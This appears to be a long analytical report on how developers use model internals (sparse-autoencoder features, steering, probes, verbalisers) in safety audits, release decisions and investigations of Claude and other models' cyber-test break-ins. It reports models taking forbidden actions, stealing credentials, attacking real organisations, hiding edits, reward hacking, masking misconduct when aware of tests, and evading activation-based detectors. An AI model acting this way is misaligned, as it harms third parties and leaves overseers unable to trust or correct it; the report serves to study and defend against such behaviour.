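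Steering shows what a feature can do, but not how much it affects the model's behavior without steering. To estimate that, the researchers took 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot, because the final model mentioned tests so often that too few of its responses didn't. Among the snapshot's responses that didn't mention a test, four of the features predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly, so other factors mostly determined whether the snapshot misbehaved.

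Behavioural tests had detected the growing number of remarks, but they couldn't show how much the model's good record depended on unspoken suspicions that it was being tested. The internal evidence suggests that some of it did. Even under suppression, though, the model's worst rate of misbehaviour on the honeypots was below that of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* also concludes that the results do not suggest a secretly misaligned model.

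There is less evidence that the experiments affected the decision to release the model. Anthropic released it and called it very likely one of the most trustworthy models yet released. The card lists no safeguard or delay that resulted from the experiments. The recommendations are for future work, which should include more realistic tests and white-box audits as a standard part of safety evaluation.

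Anthropic soon changed what it reported. In a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the company declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Haiku's responses had often identified the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic expected that the model had also suspected this in the remaining cases without mentioning it. In the passage, Anthropic bases this expectation on those responses and the similarity of the scenarios, so it could have made the same choice without examining the model's internals.

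### Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026, when Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview, it was also using the model's internals to find suspicious episodes. Anthropic listed concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and built pairs of contrasting examples to identify an SAE feature for each. It then sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Another Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those in which the feature had activated for an uninteresting reason, and people read the most worrying of the rest.

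The threshold will produce many flags. If a developer monitored 50 features, and each flagged 1% of ordinary transcripts independently of the others, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would have at least one flag. Most of the selection therefore happens in the later steps, which depend on the judgement of a Claude model.

The pipeline found some real misconduct. In one episode, Mythos Preview searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on while a "strategic manipulation" feature was active. In another, it couldn't complete a browser task with the tools it had, so it opened the computer's application finder and ran commands from there. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active during that episode.

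In a third, more ambiguous episode, the model was asked to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered this. The label describes the texts that activate the feature and isn't evidence that the model felt anything. The solution was valid, and a reader of the transcript might have let it pass, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for an action it internally represented as wrong might teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

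All three episodes left traces in the transcript. Anthropic doesn't report how many of them a language model would have found by reading the same transcripts, so it's unclear from the card how much the features added. But the company says it sometimes corrected training problems that the pipeline revealed. These corrections are the card's clearest example of internal evidence changing what Anthropic did, although the card doesn't list them or estimate their effect on the finished model. Anthropic never used the feature activations directly as a training signal.

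The card also examines destructive actions the model took while working as a coding agent inside Anthropic. In one session, a user asked it to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but it lacked the credentials to sign. When it said so, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active, along with others for persisting after failure and trying a fallback. Anthropic speculates that the drive to finish the task outweighed the model's assessment of the risk.

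To find out what made destructive actions more likely, Anthropic cut off real transcripts just before such an action and let the model continue. The researchers steered the model with SAE features and with directions for emotions and character traits. The "peaceful" and "relaxed" directions made destructive actions more common, while directions for frustration, paranoia, "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" made them less common.

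How much the model wrote before acting helps explain this counterintuitive result. Steering with the calm directions reduced its written deliberation, while steering with the others increased it, and deliberation generally made destructive actions less likely. Without steering, the calm directions were also more active than usual just before destructive actions. Anthropic plots the effects with confidence intervals, but the accompanying text gives no overall figure for how much the rate of destructive actions changed.

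A developer could use this result in training or as a warning signal, but the card doesn't say that Anthropic did either. The company ran the experiments on earlier versions of the model, in which destructive actions were more common, and warns that the findings may not fully represent the final version. It also tried to trace how training had changed the model's behaviour. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness had increased most, while deception and destructive actions had decreased slightly. The researchers found it hard to attribute these changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training.

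The model also tried to hide misconduct in a handful of cases. Ken Huang's newsletter about the card describes one in which an early version found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the change history. Features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during the relevant reasoning. An examiner would have reached the same conclusion from the behaviour alone, so the features mostly served as confirmation.

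Internal evidence was more informative about whether the model recognised tests. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the card, reports that the model privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The rate for individual turns of a conversation was much lower, because a transcript counts if any of its turns does:

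| What the analysis found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness of a test | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| A spoken remark only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

An examiner who read only the model's words would have found awareness in 1.1% of turns and missed it in another 6.5%. The internal method also clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of the turns where the model openly mentioned a test (0.3 of 1.1 percentage points). Some of those remarks may have been casual, and the researchers may have read the activations at the wrong moment. But if the method misses unspoken suspicions as often as it seems to miss spoken ones, 6.5% is a considerable undercount.

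According to the same summary, Anthropic considered the rate low enough, together with its other evidence, to claim "a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's edge-case behavior". So internal evidence was part of the case for trusting the tests. The summary doesn't include a rate that Anthropic would have considered too high.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, but for a different reason. hugobowne's *Overview* attributes the restriction to the skill at cyberattacks of the model, which had achieved the maximum score on one standard benchmark.

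### Later Claude models

Anthropic used the same monitoring method for Claude Opus 4.7, and this time the most important result was unfavourable. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, an unsigned summary, the model mentioned evaluation in fewer than 1% of transcripts from the baseline audit. But suppressing its internal signs of test awareness increased deceptive behaviour by more than it had in earlier models, though the summary doesn't give the size of the increase.

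If the summary is accurate, this is the best example so far of a case where examining a model's internals exposed a problem that its behaviour hid, since a model that almost never mentions tests appears to take them at face value. It is also the clearest example of such a finding not delaying a release. Anthropic said the problem needed further work and had not fully resolved it when the model came out. Anthropic had asked Mythos Preview to review a near-final draft of the alignment section. The model noted that the assessment had been written under time pressure, with open questions about test awareness, and Anthropic broadly agreed.

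Anthropic may have had good reasons to go ahead. A larger increase from a very low starting point might still leave the model safer than its predecessors, as it did with Sonnet 4.5. The summary doesn't compare the model's safety with that of its predecessors.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, followed in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable has extra safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Like the restriction on Mythos Preview, these safeguards address what people could do with the model's skills rather than how the model might behave.

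Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The company has said that all its recent system cards, which would include the one for Opus 5.5, contain evidence from interpretability. In that statement, the company didn't identify a finding about Opus 5.5 or a decision that depended on one.

Test awareness became a more pressing concern with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both models' outputs included suspicions of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

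Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a contained environment), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The drop is encouraging, but part of it could be because Mythos 5.2 more often recognised the tasks as a test. Repeating the tasks while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, with random directions as a control, would help to separate this effect from a real improvement in behaviour.

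Anthropic lists interpretability research among its evidence on the 5.2 models, along with monitoring during training, internal transcripts and external testing. Help Net Security doesn't report the results of the interpretability research. Anthropic judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low, and Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Mowshowitz is more critical of the thresholds for biological and cyber capabilities, and asks what results would have changed Anthropic's mind. The same question applies to the evidence from models' internals. Anthropic was reassured that the steered version of Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than its predecessors. It could make that comparison a condition of release before running the experiment, but the condition would be lenient if the predecessor had behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, sabotaged research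 in over 40% of the test scenarios.

### Other explanations of the findings

A feature for deception can fire when a model reads a news story about fraud or writes dialogue for a dishonest character, so its activation doesn't necessarily mean that the model is deceiving someone. Anthropic's pipeline is meant to filter out such cases, but it relies on a Claude model to judge which contexts are innocent. That judgment would be difficult if a model misbehaved while treating its situation as fiction.

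Even a feature that fires during real misconduct may inhibit it. When Anthropic amplified the "unsafe and risky code" feature in the episode where Mythos Preview searched for credentials, the model searched less because it more often declared the task unsafe and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but then the model didn't consider looking for credentials and approached the task in ordinary ways. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misconduct and strong amplification prevented it.

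Anthropic suggests that such features combine an idea with disapproval of it. Amplifying such a feature slightly evokes the idea, and amplifying it strongly triggers a refusal. As evidence, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to this feature all represent negative, agitated states, with "hateful" first. The top three had a similarity of 0.13, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would usually have a similarity much closer to 0, so the overlap is probably real, but it is small.

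An examiner who tried only one strength could have misjudged what the feature does. These experiments need a range of strengths in both directions, and someone has to read the outputs as well as count them.

Another difficulty is that verbalisers can invent details. Anthropic acknowledges this, but regards consistent mentions of a concept, especially across several tokens, as solid evidence that the model represents it. Repetition helps to rule out random errors, but it is less useful against systematic ones, because neighbouring activations share most of their context and the same verbaliser describes them all.

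The two methods can also give results that seem to conflict. A safety classifier once stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model wrote that the classifier was right, then produced a version that left a place for the user to add the setting. SAE features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote, although its text mentioned none of these. But the verbaliser's output for activations from the moment of the block described the workaround as legitimate.

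Anthropic's explanation is that the features tracked the model getting round a check, but not any belief that this was wrong. That may well be right, but an explanation devised after seeing both results could have been made to fit many other combinations of results. Whether the model believed it was doing something wrong matters for a release, because deliberate evasion would be more worrying than a misjudgement about what the rules allow. The researchers could test the explanation by predicting how the features and the verbaliser would respond to workarounds that the user had clearly permitted.

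The suppression experiments have the opposite problem, because the intervention may change more than the model's sense of being tested. The steered Sonnet 4.5 deleted the incriminating files without reasoning aloud about it, which is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that steering either made the model take whatever actions were available without considering the ethics or somewhat damaged its reasoning. Later work on Mythos Preview makes both explanations more plausible, because directions that reduced deliberation in that model also increased destructive actions. Suppressing the sense of being tested might lead to misconduct in the same way, whether or not the model came to believe the scenario was real.

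Anthropic excluded transcripts that a classifier judged to be garbled, but a model can write fluently and still reason less carefully. A stricter check would measure how much the steered model deliberates and how well it does on difficult tasks unrelated to ethics. Steering with random features caused no misconduct on the honeypots, which partly addresses this concern.

A direction might also mix awareness of tests with ethical concepts, so that suppressing one would suppress the other. Anthropic can't rule this out, but notes that its prompt pairs never mention good or bad conduct and that the texts that activate its features do not appear to be about ethics. It adds that the link between awareness and good behaviour may be innocent, since recognising a test may simply remind the model of its principles. Even if that is the explanation, tests would make the model look safer than it is in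 use.

Anthropic also accepts that, even with better steering, perfect knowledge of how a model behaves in a contrived scenario would not be enough to predict how it behaves in a realistic, high-stakes one. Examiners therefore need to observe the model in such settings too.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

It is harder to tell how far other developers examine their models' internals before a release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, finds OpenAI's system card for that model stingy compared with Anthropic's very long ones, so any apparent difference may partly reflect how much each company publishes. OpenAI's description of how it measures alignment lists only behavioural methods. But OpenAI reportedly runs classifiers on its models' activations during deployment, and Google has put probes into Gemini, so both companies have at least some of the necessary tools.

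It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has based any release decision on a model's internals. We can't infer the answer from a release report that omits the subject, because a company may examine activations and keep the results private. But the omission leaves regulators and customers with nothing to check. By contrast, Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 contains enough detail for outsiders to notice that one of its controls was weaker for some directions than for others.

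OpenAI and Apollo Research jointly studied the effect of test awareness by editing o3's written reasoning instead of steering its activations. Editing text takes far less preparation and does not require choosing a direction and a steering strength, but it can remove only the suspicions that a model writes down.

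## Investigating incidents and correcting training

After a model does something harmful, its developer needs to know how the model understood its situation. An agent that attacks a company because it mistakes the company for part of an exercise needs different training from one that recognises a real company and attacks it anyway. The developer also needs to know which part of the training led to the behaviour, or the developer may change the wrong part.

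Investigators start with a record of real misconduct, which examiners usually lack before a model's release. A developer that has kept the transcript and the model's weights can recompute the activations even if nobody recorded them at the time.

### The break-ins by Claude models

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found a fourth case in August. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret data. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them with access.

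In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 found that someone at its fictional target regularly installed a Python package that nobody had registered on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model signed up with a disposable email address and published a malicious package under that name. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all scanners that security companies use to examine new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the live database of the company running it.

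In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 generally described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this description and attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures. It revised that diagnosis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said.

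### Whether Mythos 5 believed its own account

Most of the evidence for the revision came from experiments on the transcript. Anthropic showed each piece of tool output from the incident, by itself, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled such evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

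The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, after adding signs that the network was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, much the same as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

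In these replays, evidence of realism had little effect on what the model did. The replays couldn't establish whether the model doubted its own account while writing it, so Anthropic investigated this with natural language autoencoders (the verbalisers it had published in May) and a tool called the template lens. The lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word in a large body of text, much as the cat score compared a sentence with the average text about cats.

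| Question | Tool | Finding | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Mythos 5 have unspoken doubts when it called the environment simulated? | Template lens | Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| The same | Verbaliser | A "this is real" signal in 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None reported |
| Was Mythos 5 rationalising when it answered follow-up questions? | Verbaliser | Stable signs in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None reported |
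| Was an internal research model, involved in another break-in, rationalising in its answers? | Verbaliser | Stable signs in 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the targets were real and stopped |

Anthropic calls the results on Mythos 5 inconclusive by themselves and "weakly suggestive" of a mismatch between what the model wrote and what it represented internally. The results don't support a much stronger conclusion, because the template lens difference is only 3.4 percentage points and an agent can be uncertain about many things besides whether the internet is real, such as whether its next command will work.

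The 19% is harder to interpret without a comparison. In one example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated Stripe checkout, while the verbaliser's description referred to "a real Stripe Checkout page". But "real" could also mean that the page had loaded properly. Running the same analysis on an actually simulated exercise would show how often the verbaliser produces such phrases there too.

Anthropic itself suggests that the signs of rationalisation, such as the description "building a justification for continuing", may just summarise the text. The answers did contain arguments that the environment was simulated, and the model probably would have carried on with its task. To count as stable, a sign had to cover at least ten tokens in at least three of five descriptions of the same answer. This guards against random invention, but it doesn't rule out that the descriptions are summaries.

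The comparison for the internal research model addresses this objection but may be too small to settle it. In 225 of 300 answers to one question, the model wrote that it would not proceed against real targets, but it continued anyway in 210 of those and stopped in the other 15. If those 15 were the whole comparison group, and the true rate of signals were the same 5%, the chance of finding no signals would be about 48%.

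Anthropic's researchers say they trust written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because they have more experience interpreting them, and are less certain about replays and interpretability. They concluded that Mythos 5 had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. They could have reached both conclusions from the replays and follow-up questions alone, so the interpretability evidence mostly corroborated them.

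Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. In 89% of answers, the model said that the company was real, and in 75% it said that it had permission. Adding a web domain registration record that pointed to a years-old business did not change its actions. A banner prohibiting access reduced how often it engaged the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction stopped it completely. Training the model to recognise real systems would therefore not have fixed the problem, which was that it assumed it had permission.

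### Investigations from transcripts

In July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, as it usually did for cybersecurity tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

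The institute's investigators examined whether the model would have stopped if it had understood that the maintainer was a real person (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They used compaction, in which software replaces the history of a long agent run with a summary so that the model can keep working. They produced a summary of the run up to just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the attack.

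After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on how the question was worded. For three of the six models, the gap remained clear when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real.

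Anthropic's replays of the same incident also suggest that Mythos 5 was unusual. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

This evidence from written reasoning, replays and questions is stronger than what Anthropic got from activations. But it doesn't explain why the model's answers differed from its actions. Mythos 5 may have represented the maintainer as a real person throughout and attacked anyway, or it may have considered whether the maintainer was real only when someone asked. Investigators with access to activations could train a probe to distinguish real people from invented characters and apply it during the attack. High scores for "real person" would suggest that the model was indifferent to harm, whereas low scores would suggest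 that training should get it to consider whether people are real.

Internal methods could also help when models suspect they are being tested, a problem that affected the comparison between models. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 produced no attacks for them to analyse, and they think this may be partly because it suspected that someone was testing its alignment. Suppressing such suspicions, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, would help to show whether a model is being cautious about people or about being tested.

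In its August report on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Henry's word search of the report found no mention of activations. METR's conclusion may be correct, but Anthropic had to revise a similar inference from its models' words six weeks after publishing it. OpenAI had the weights and could have checked which concepts were active in the agents leading up to the break-in.

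### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic then looked for the source of the biased reasoning in reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and whatever scored well is strengthened. Anthropic used language models to flag sampled attempts in which the model recognised a rule and argued its way around it. For Mythos 5, the rate was 3.4% early in RL and 2.0% late. Most often, in 42% of flagged cases, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for the violation.

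Mythos 5 used the excuse from the incident, that reckless acts were fine because nothing was real, in about 0.025% of its attempts. Most of these attempts were at computer tasks in which a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. In one, the model paid for a ticket with a colleague's card because it was in "a sandbox anyway". The model was right that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic suggests that so much training in simulations may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

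If RL had been consistently rewarding such excuses, their frequency should have increased, but it fell. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it did find that the released model's training lacked one kind of task. In these tasks, a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and the model earned reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, and trained one version of the model with them and another without. Employees found the version trained without them much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, so Anthropic released that one.

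Anthropic later resumed training from a checkpoint in the middle of the run, using a larger set of such tasks. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning. The new version ended at about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. The experiment supports adding them as a remedy, although nobody had found the original cause, and it did not require interpretability.

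Investigators who want to trace a behaviour to particular training examples can use training-data attribution, which Barez and colleagues cover in their survey. One approach is to search the training data for passages that match the output. Another uses gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would alter the model's error on a piece of text. For a training example A and a harmful response B,

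reduction in error on B from one training step on A ≈ η × (gradient on A · gradient on B)

where η is the size of the step. Suppose that a model has two weights, that the gradients are (1, 2) and (2, 0.5), and that η is 0.1. The result is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, so training on A lowers the error on B and makes the harmful response more likely. A method called TracIn adds up such products over checkpoints saved during training.

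In a real model, each gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so investigators have to compress or approximate the gradients. The method also works best when a few examples have a large influence. If Mythos 5 learned to assume it was in a simulation from a huge number of simulated tasks, each task would get a tiny score, and a list of the highest-scoring examples would not reveal the cause.

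### Features that predict broad misbehaviour

Training a model to cheat on tasks can also lead it to break into other people's systems. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its eight production models carried out the attack. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that the researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack (get high scores by exploiting flaws in tasks) did so in 38% of runs.

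Researchers had seen a similar effect in 2025, which they called emergent misalignment. After further training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal cause. They trained GPT-4o on bad advice in single fields, such as health or car maintenance, to produce more misaligned models. They used an SAE to measure which features became more active after this training, then steered with those features to see which affected behaviour.

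The feature with the strongest effect, named "toxic persona", responded in ordinary text mainly to the words of morally dubious characters. Amplifying it in the original model produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the badly trained models made them behave better. Its activation also distinguished the misaligned models in the study from the others. In some mixtures of good and bad data, the feature was more active than usual even though the behavioural tests detected no problem, so a developer could use it as an early warning.

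The damage was easy to reverse. The model trained on insecure code returned to a misalignment score of zero after 30 training steps on 120 examples of secure code. This is encouraging for developers who catch such a problem early. But these faults, like most planted ones, came from brief training on a narrow topic, and a disposition that develops over months of RL may be harder to remove. A behavioural score of zero also doesn't guarantee that the model would stay aligned if it were trained on similar bad data again.

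Comparing a model before and after training can pick out features that changed without affecting the behaviour in question. OpenAI's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025) describes a method that needs only one model. For each feature, the researchers estimated

contribution to an answer ≈ strength of the feature × change in the answer's score per unit of strength

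They compared these contributions between good and bad answers from the same model, then used steering to confirm the most important features. One feature, associated with provocative language, was important in both a case of broad misalignment and a case where the model wrongly validated users' beliefs.

These studies identified features that control misbehaviour in models with known faults. The clearest published example for a production model is still Claude Mythos Preview, where Anthropic used features to find problems in the model's training. When Anthropic investigated Mythos 5, it instead used language models to search the training record.

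### Training against an internal detector

A developer that has found a feature for misconduct could penalise it directly during training, with an objective such as

reward = task score − λ × detector score

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can lower its detector score by giving up the misconduct. It can also continue the misconduct and represent it differently. In the imaginary three-neuron model, the cat direction was (0.8, 0, 0.35) and the cut-off was 0.5. If training penalised the cat score, the model could shift its information about cats to the middle neuron. Activations of (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) would score only 0.115, even for a text about nothing but cats. The detector would then indicate success whether or not the misconduct had stopped, and the developer could no longer rely on it in an audit.

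*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested this danger by using a lie detector, which reads a model's activations, to help decide which answers training should reward. With one RL method, some models learned to evade the detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough of the lies or when training strongly penalized drifting from the original model. Another method kept deception under 25% at realistic detection rates. It learned from a fixed set of answers, so the model had no chance to explore ways around the detector.

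Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which studied models that could cheat at programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers. The models' activations drifted during RL with or without a penalty for being flagged by the detector, so the penalty wasn't what taught models to disguise them. The penalty encouraged some models to write answers that the detector didn't flag, typically by including a justification for the cheating. Training could still produce honest models if the penalty and the limit on drift were both strong enough.

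Models can mislead detectors that read their text, which is one of the better arguments for using detectors that read their internal activity. Anthropic ran an offline monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.8, over the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the claim in the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When it saw only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. If Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 to satisfy the monitor that read its reasoning, the training would not have penalized persuasive excuses.

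Anthropic's cyber classifier probes flagged over 40% of the turns in each of the three main transcripts. The probes responded to hacking in general, and many of the flagged turns came before the models reached the internet, so the scores would have been of little use for teaching a model to stop at the boundary of an exercise. A training signal for that purpose would have to detect what the model represents about its target, and the verbaliser results suggest that nobody can yet measure this reliably enough.

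Supporters of training on internal signals can also point out that some faults hardly appear in the output. A person grading a long agent run may see a plausible argument and a successful result, with no sign that the model internally represented the argument as doubtful. If rewards depend only on behaviour, training may favour models that are good at appearing honest. Adding an imperfect internal signal might still work better than rewarding behaviour alone, particularly when researchers limit how far the model drifts during training.

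The argument for keeping detectors out of training is that their failure would be hard to notice. A developer would see the same low scores whether the probe still worked or the model had learned to evade it. Holding a second probe back for audits helps, but if both probes rely on a similar direction in the activations, training against one may disable the other. The developer would be giving up a source of independent evidence when written reasoning is becoming less informative. That seems unwise for a detector of serious deception, but losing a detector of minor factual errors would matter less because people can check those errors in other ways.

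Anthropic was more cautious with Mythos Preview, correcting problems that the features revealed without rewarding the model for low activations. This creates much less pressure towards models that evade the detector, but still some. A team that kept changing the training until the features stopped activating would be selecting for models that don't trigger them, even if it never penalized a model for high activations.

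Developers who train against a probe can check for evasion by fitting a new probe afterwards on new labelled examples of misconduct. If the new probe detects cases that the old one misses, the model still represents the misconduct, but the old probe no longer measures it. If neither probe detects anything, the model may have stopped misbehaving, or it may represent the misconduct in a way that simple probes can't detect. To find out which, the developer would need tasks where misconduct is possible and leaves evidence that doesn't depend on the model's activations or explanations.

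## Organising the work inside a company

Staff need time to fit a new probe, hold a second one back for audits and check whether training has disabled either of them, often in the weeks when the company is preparing to release a model. Even successful research can finish too late to affect the release, or reach people who have no authority to act on it.

### Fitting the work into a release schedule

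Anthropic warned that the time before a release may be too short to finish interpretability work. The company had three releases between September and November 2026, two in the same month. A team that needed two months for each would have fallen behind by the second.

For each new model, the team has to rebuild many of its tools, not only its probes:

| Component | What the team can usually reuse | What it has to redo |
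|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Nearly all of them | Add new kinds of misuse |
| Probe | The design and training code | Weights, threshold and tests |
| Sparse autoencoder | The training code and the texts | Collect activations and train a new dictionary |
| Feature labels | The labelling procedure | Every label, since feature 4,012 in the new dictionary is unrelated to the old feature 4,012 |
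| Steering directions | The pairs of contrasting prompts | Directions, strengths and random controls |
| Verbaliser | The training code | The trained verbaliser |

Even the reusable parts need checking. Kramár and colleagues had 2,147 long prompts containing cyberattacks, but 1,711 of them matched attacks in the probes' training data. That left only 436 for testing whether a probe could detect unfamiliar attacks.

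A good probe design may also show no advantage when tested on another model. The same team tried its designs on Gemma 2 9B, with tasks such as classifying news and judging ethical statements. The plain attention probe had the highest median score, 0.983, where 1 is perfect, and a version with the ten-token window scored 0.979. The Gemma tasks did not include very long prompts, on which the windowed probe had done far better, so a company that chose its design from the Gemma results would have picked the wrong one for Gemini.

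Labelling the features in a dictionary can take as much computation as training the dictionary. If a language model labels a million features and reads 20 passages of 100 tokens for each, it reads two billion tokens before anyone has investigated the behaviour of the model being studied.

A developer can save time by starting interpretability work on a snapshot of the model taken before training ends, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, but the findings may not fully apply to the final version. A reasonable compromise is to build the tools and explore on the snapshot, then repeat on the final model only the experiments that could change the decision.

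Automation should also help. Google's researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, to search for better probe designs. The search closed about half the gap between an attention probe's performance and perfect performance on their test. In a different area of safety, Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks took 24 to 48 hours to match or beat what outside participants had found over weeks or months. Neither result shows that a machine can interpret an ambiguous feature, which is probably the slower part of an audit.

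If the work is still unfinished on the planned date, someone has to decide whether to wait. Anthropic's now retired goal was to finish its audit before publicly releasing any model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. For internal use, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer could, and usually would, allow a temporary deployment before the audit was complete, provided the company finished the audit and sought a second approval within a reasonable period. The goal did not give the interpretability team a veto.

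This arrangement lets researchers examine a model while colleagues use it, but internal use also has risks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved. If staff give a model network access and credentials before an audit is finished, the audit may come too late to prevent the most serious harm.

### Getting activations out of serving software

To keep processors busy, the software that runs a model for customers mixes tokens from many requests into one batch, cuts long prompts into pieces, and divides the calculation among several processors. An engineer who simply saved the activations would get rows from unrelated conversations, with some possibly duplicated and others incomplete.

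Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company dealt with this on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with about a trillion parameters. Its engineers modified SGLang, a widely used serving program, to work in three steps:

1. The processor copies the activations into a reserved area of its own memory and goes straight back to running the model.
2. A separate process moves the copy into the computer's ordinary memory.
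3. Another process works out which conversation each row came from, compresses the data and writes them to disk.

The modified program handled 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). At that speed, the three billion tokens that Goodfire wanted for an SAE take about 60 hours on one machine, or six hours on ten. At 100 tokens a second, they would take 347 days. Ten machines running for six hours use only 480 GPU-hours, so for a large developer, engineers who understand both the serving program and the researchers' needs are probably scarcer than GPUs.

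These figures come from the vendor, Goodfire, which doesn't report how fast the machines ran without the extra copying. Goodfire also had an easier job than a company that monitors live answers, because it passed finished texts through the model and could ignore the slower phase in which a model generates one token at a time. It therefore left out support for CUDA graphs, prerecorded sequences of GPU operations that speed up that phase but make it harder to insert an extra step. A live monitor has to work during that phase without slowing it much.

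Monitors have one great advantage, which is that they don't need to store activations. The computer can calculate the probe's score and discard the rest. Even an attention probe, which weighs every token in a conversation, can work like this. Each part (or "head") of the probe computes

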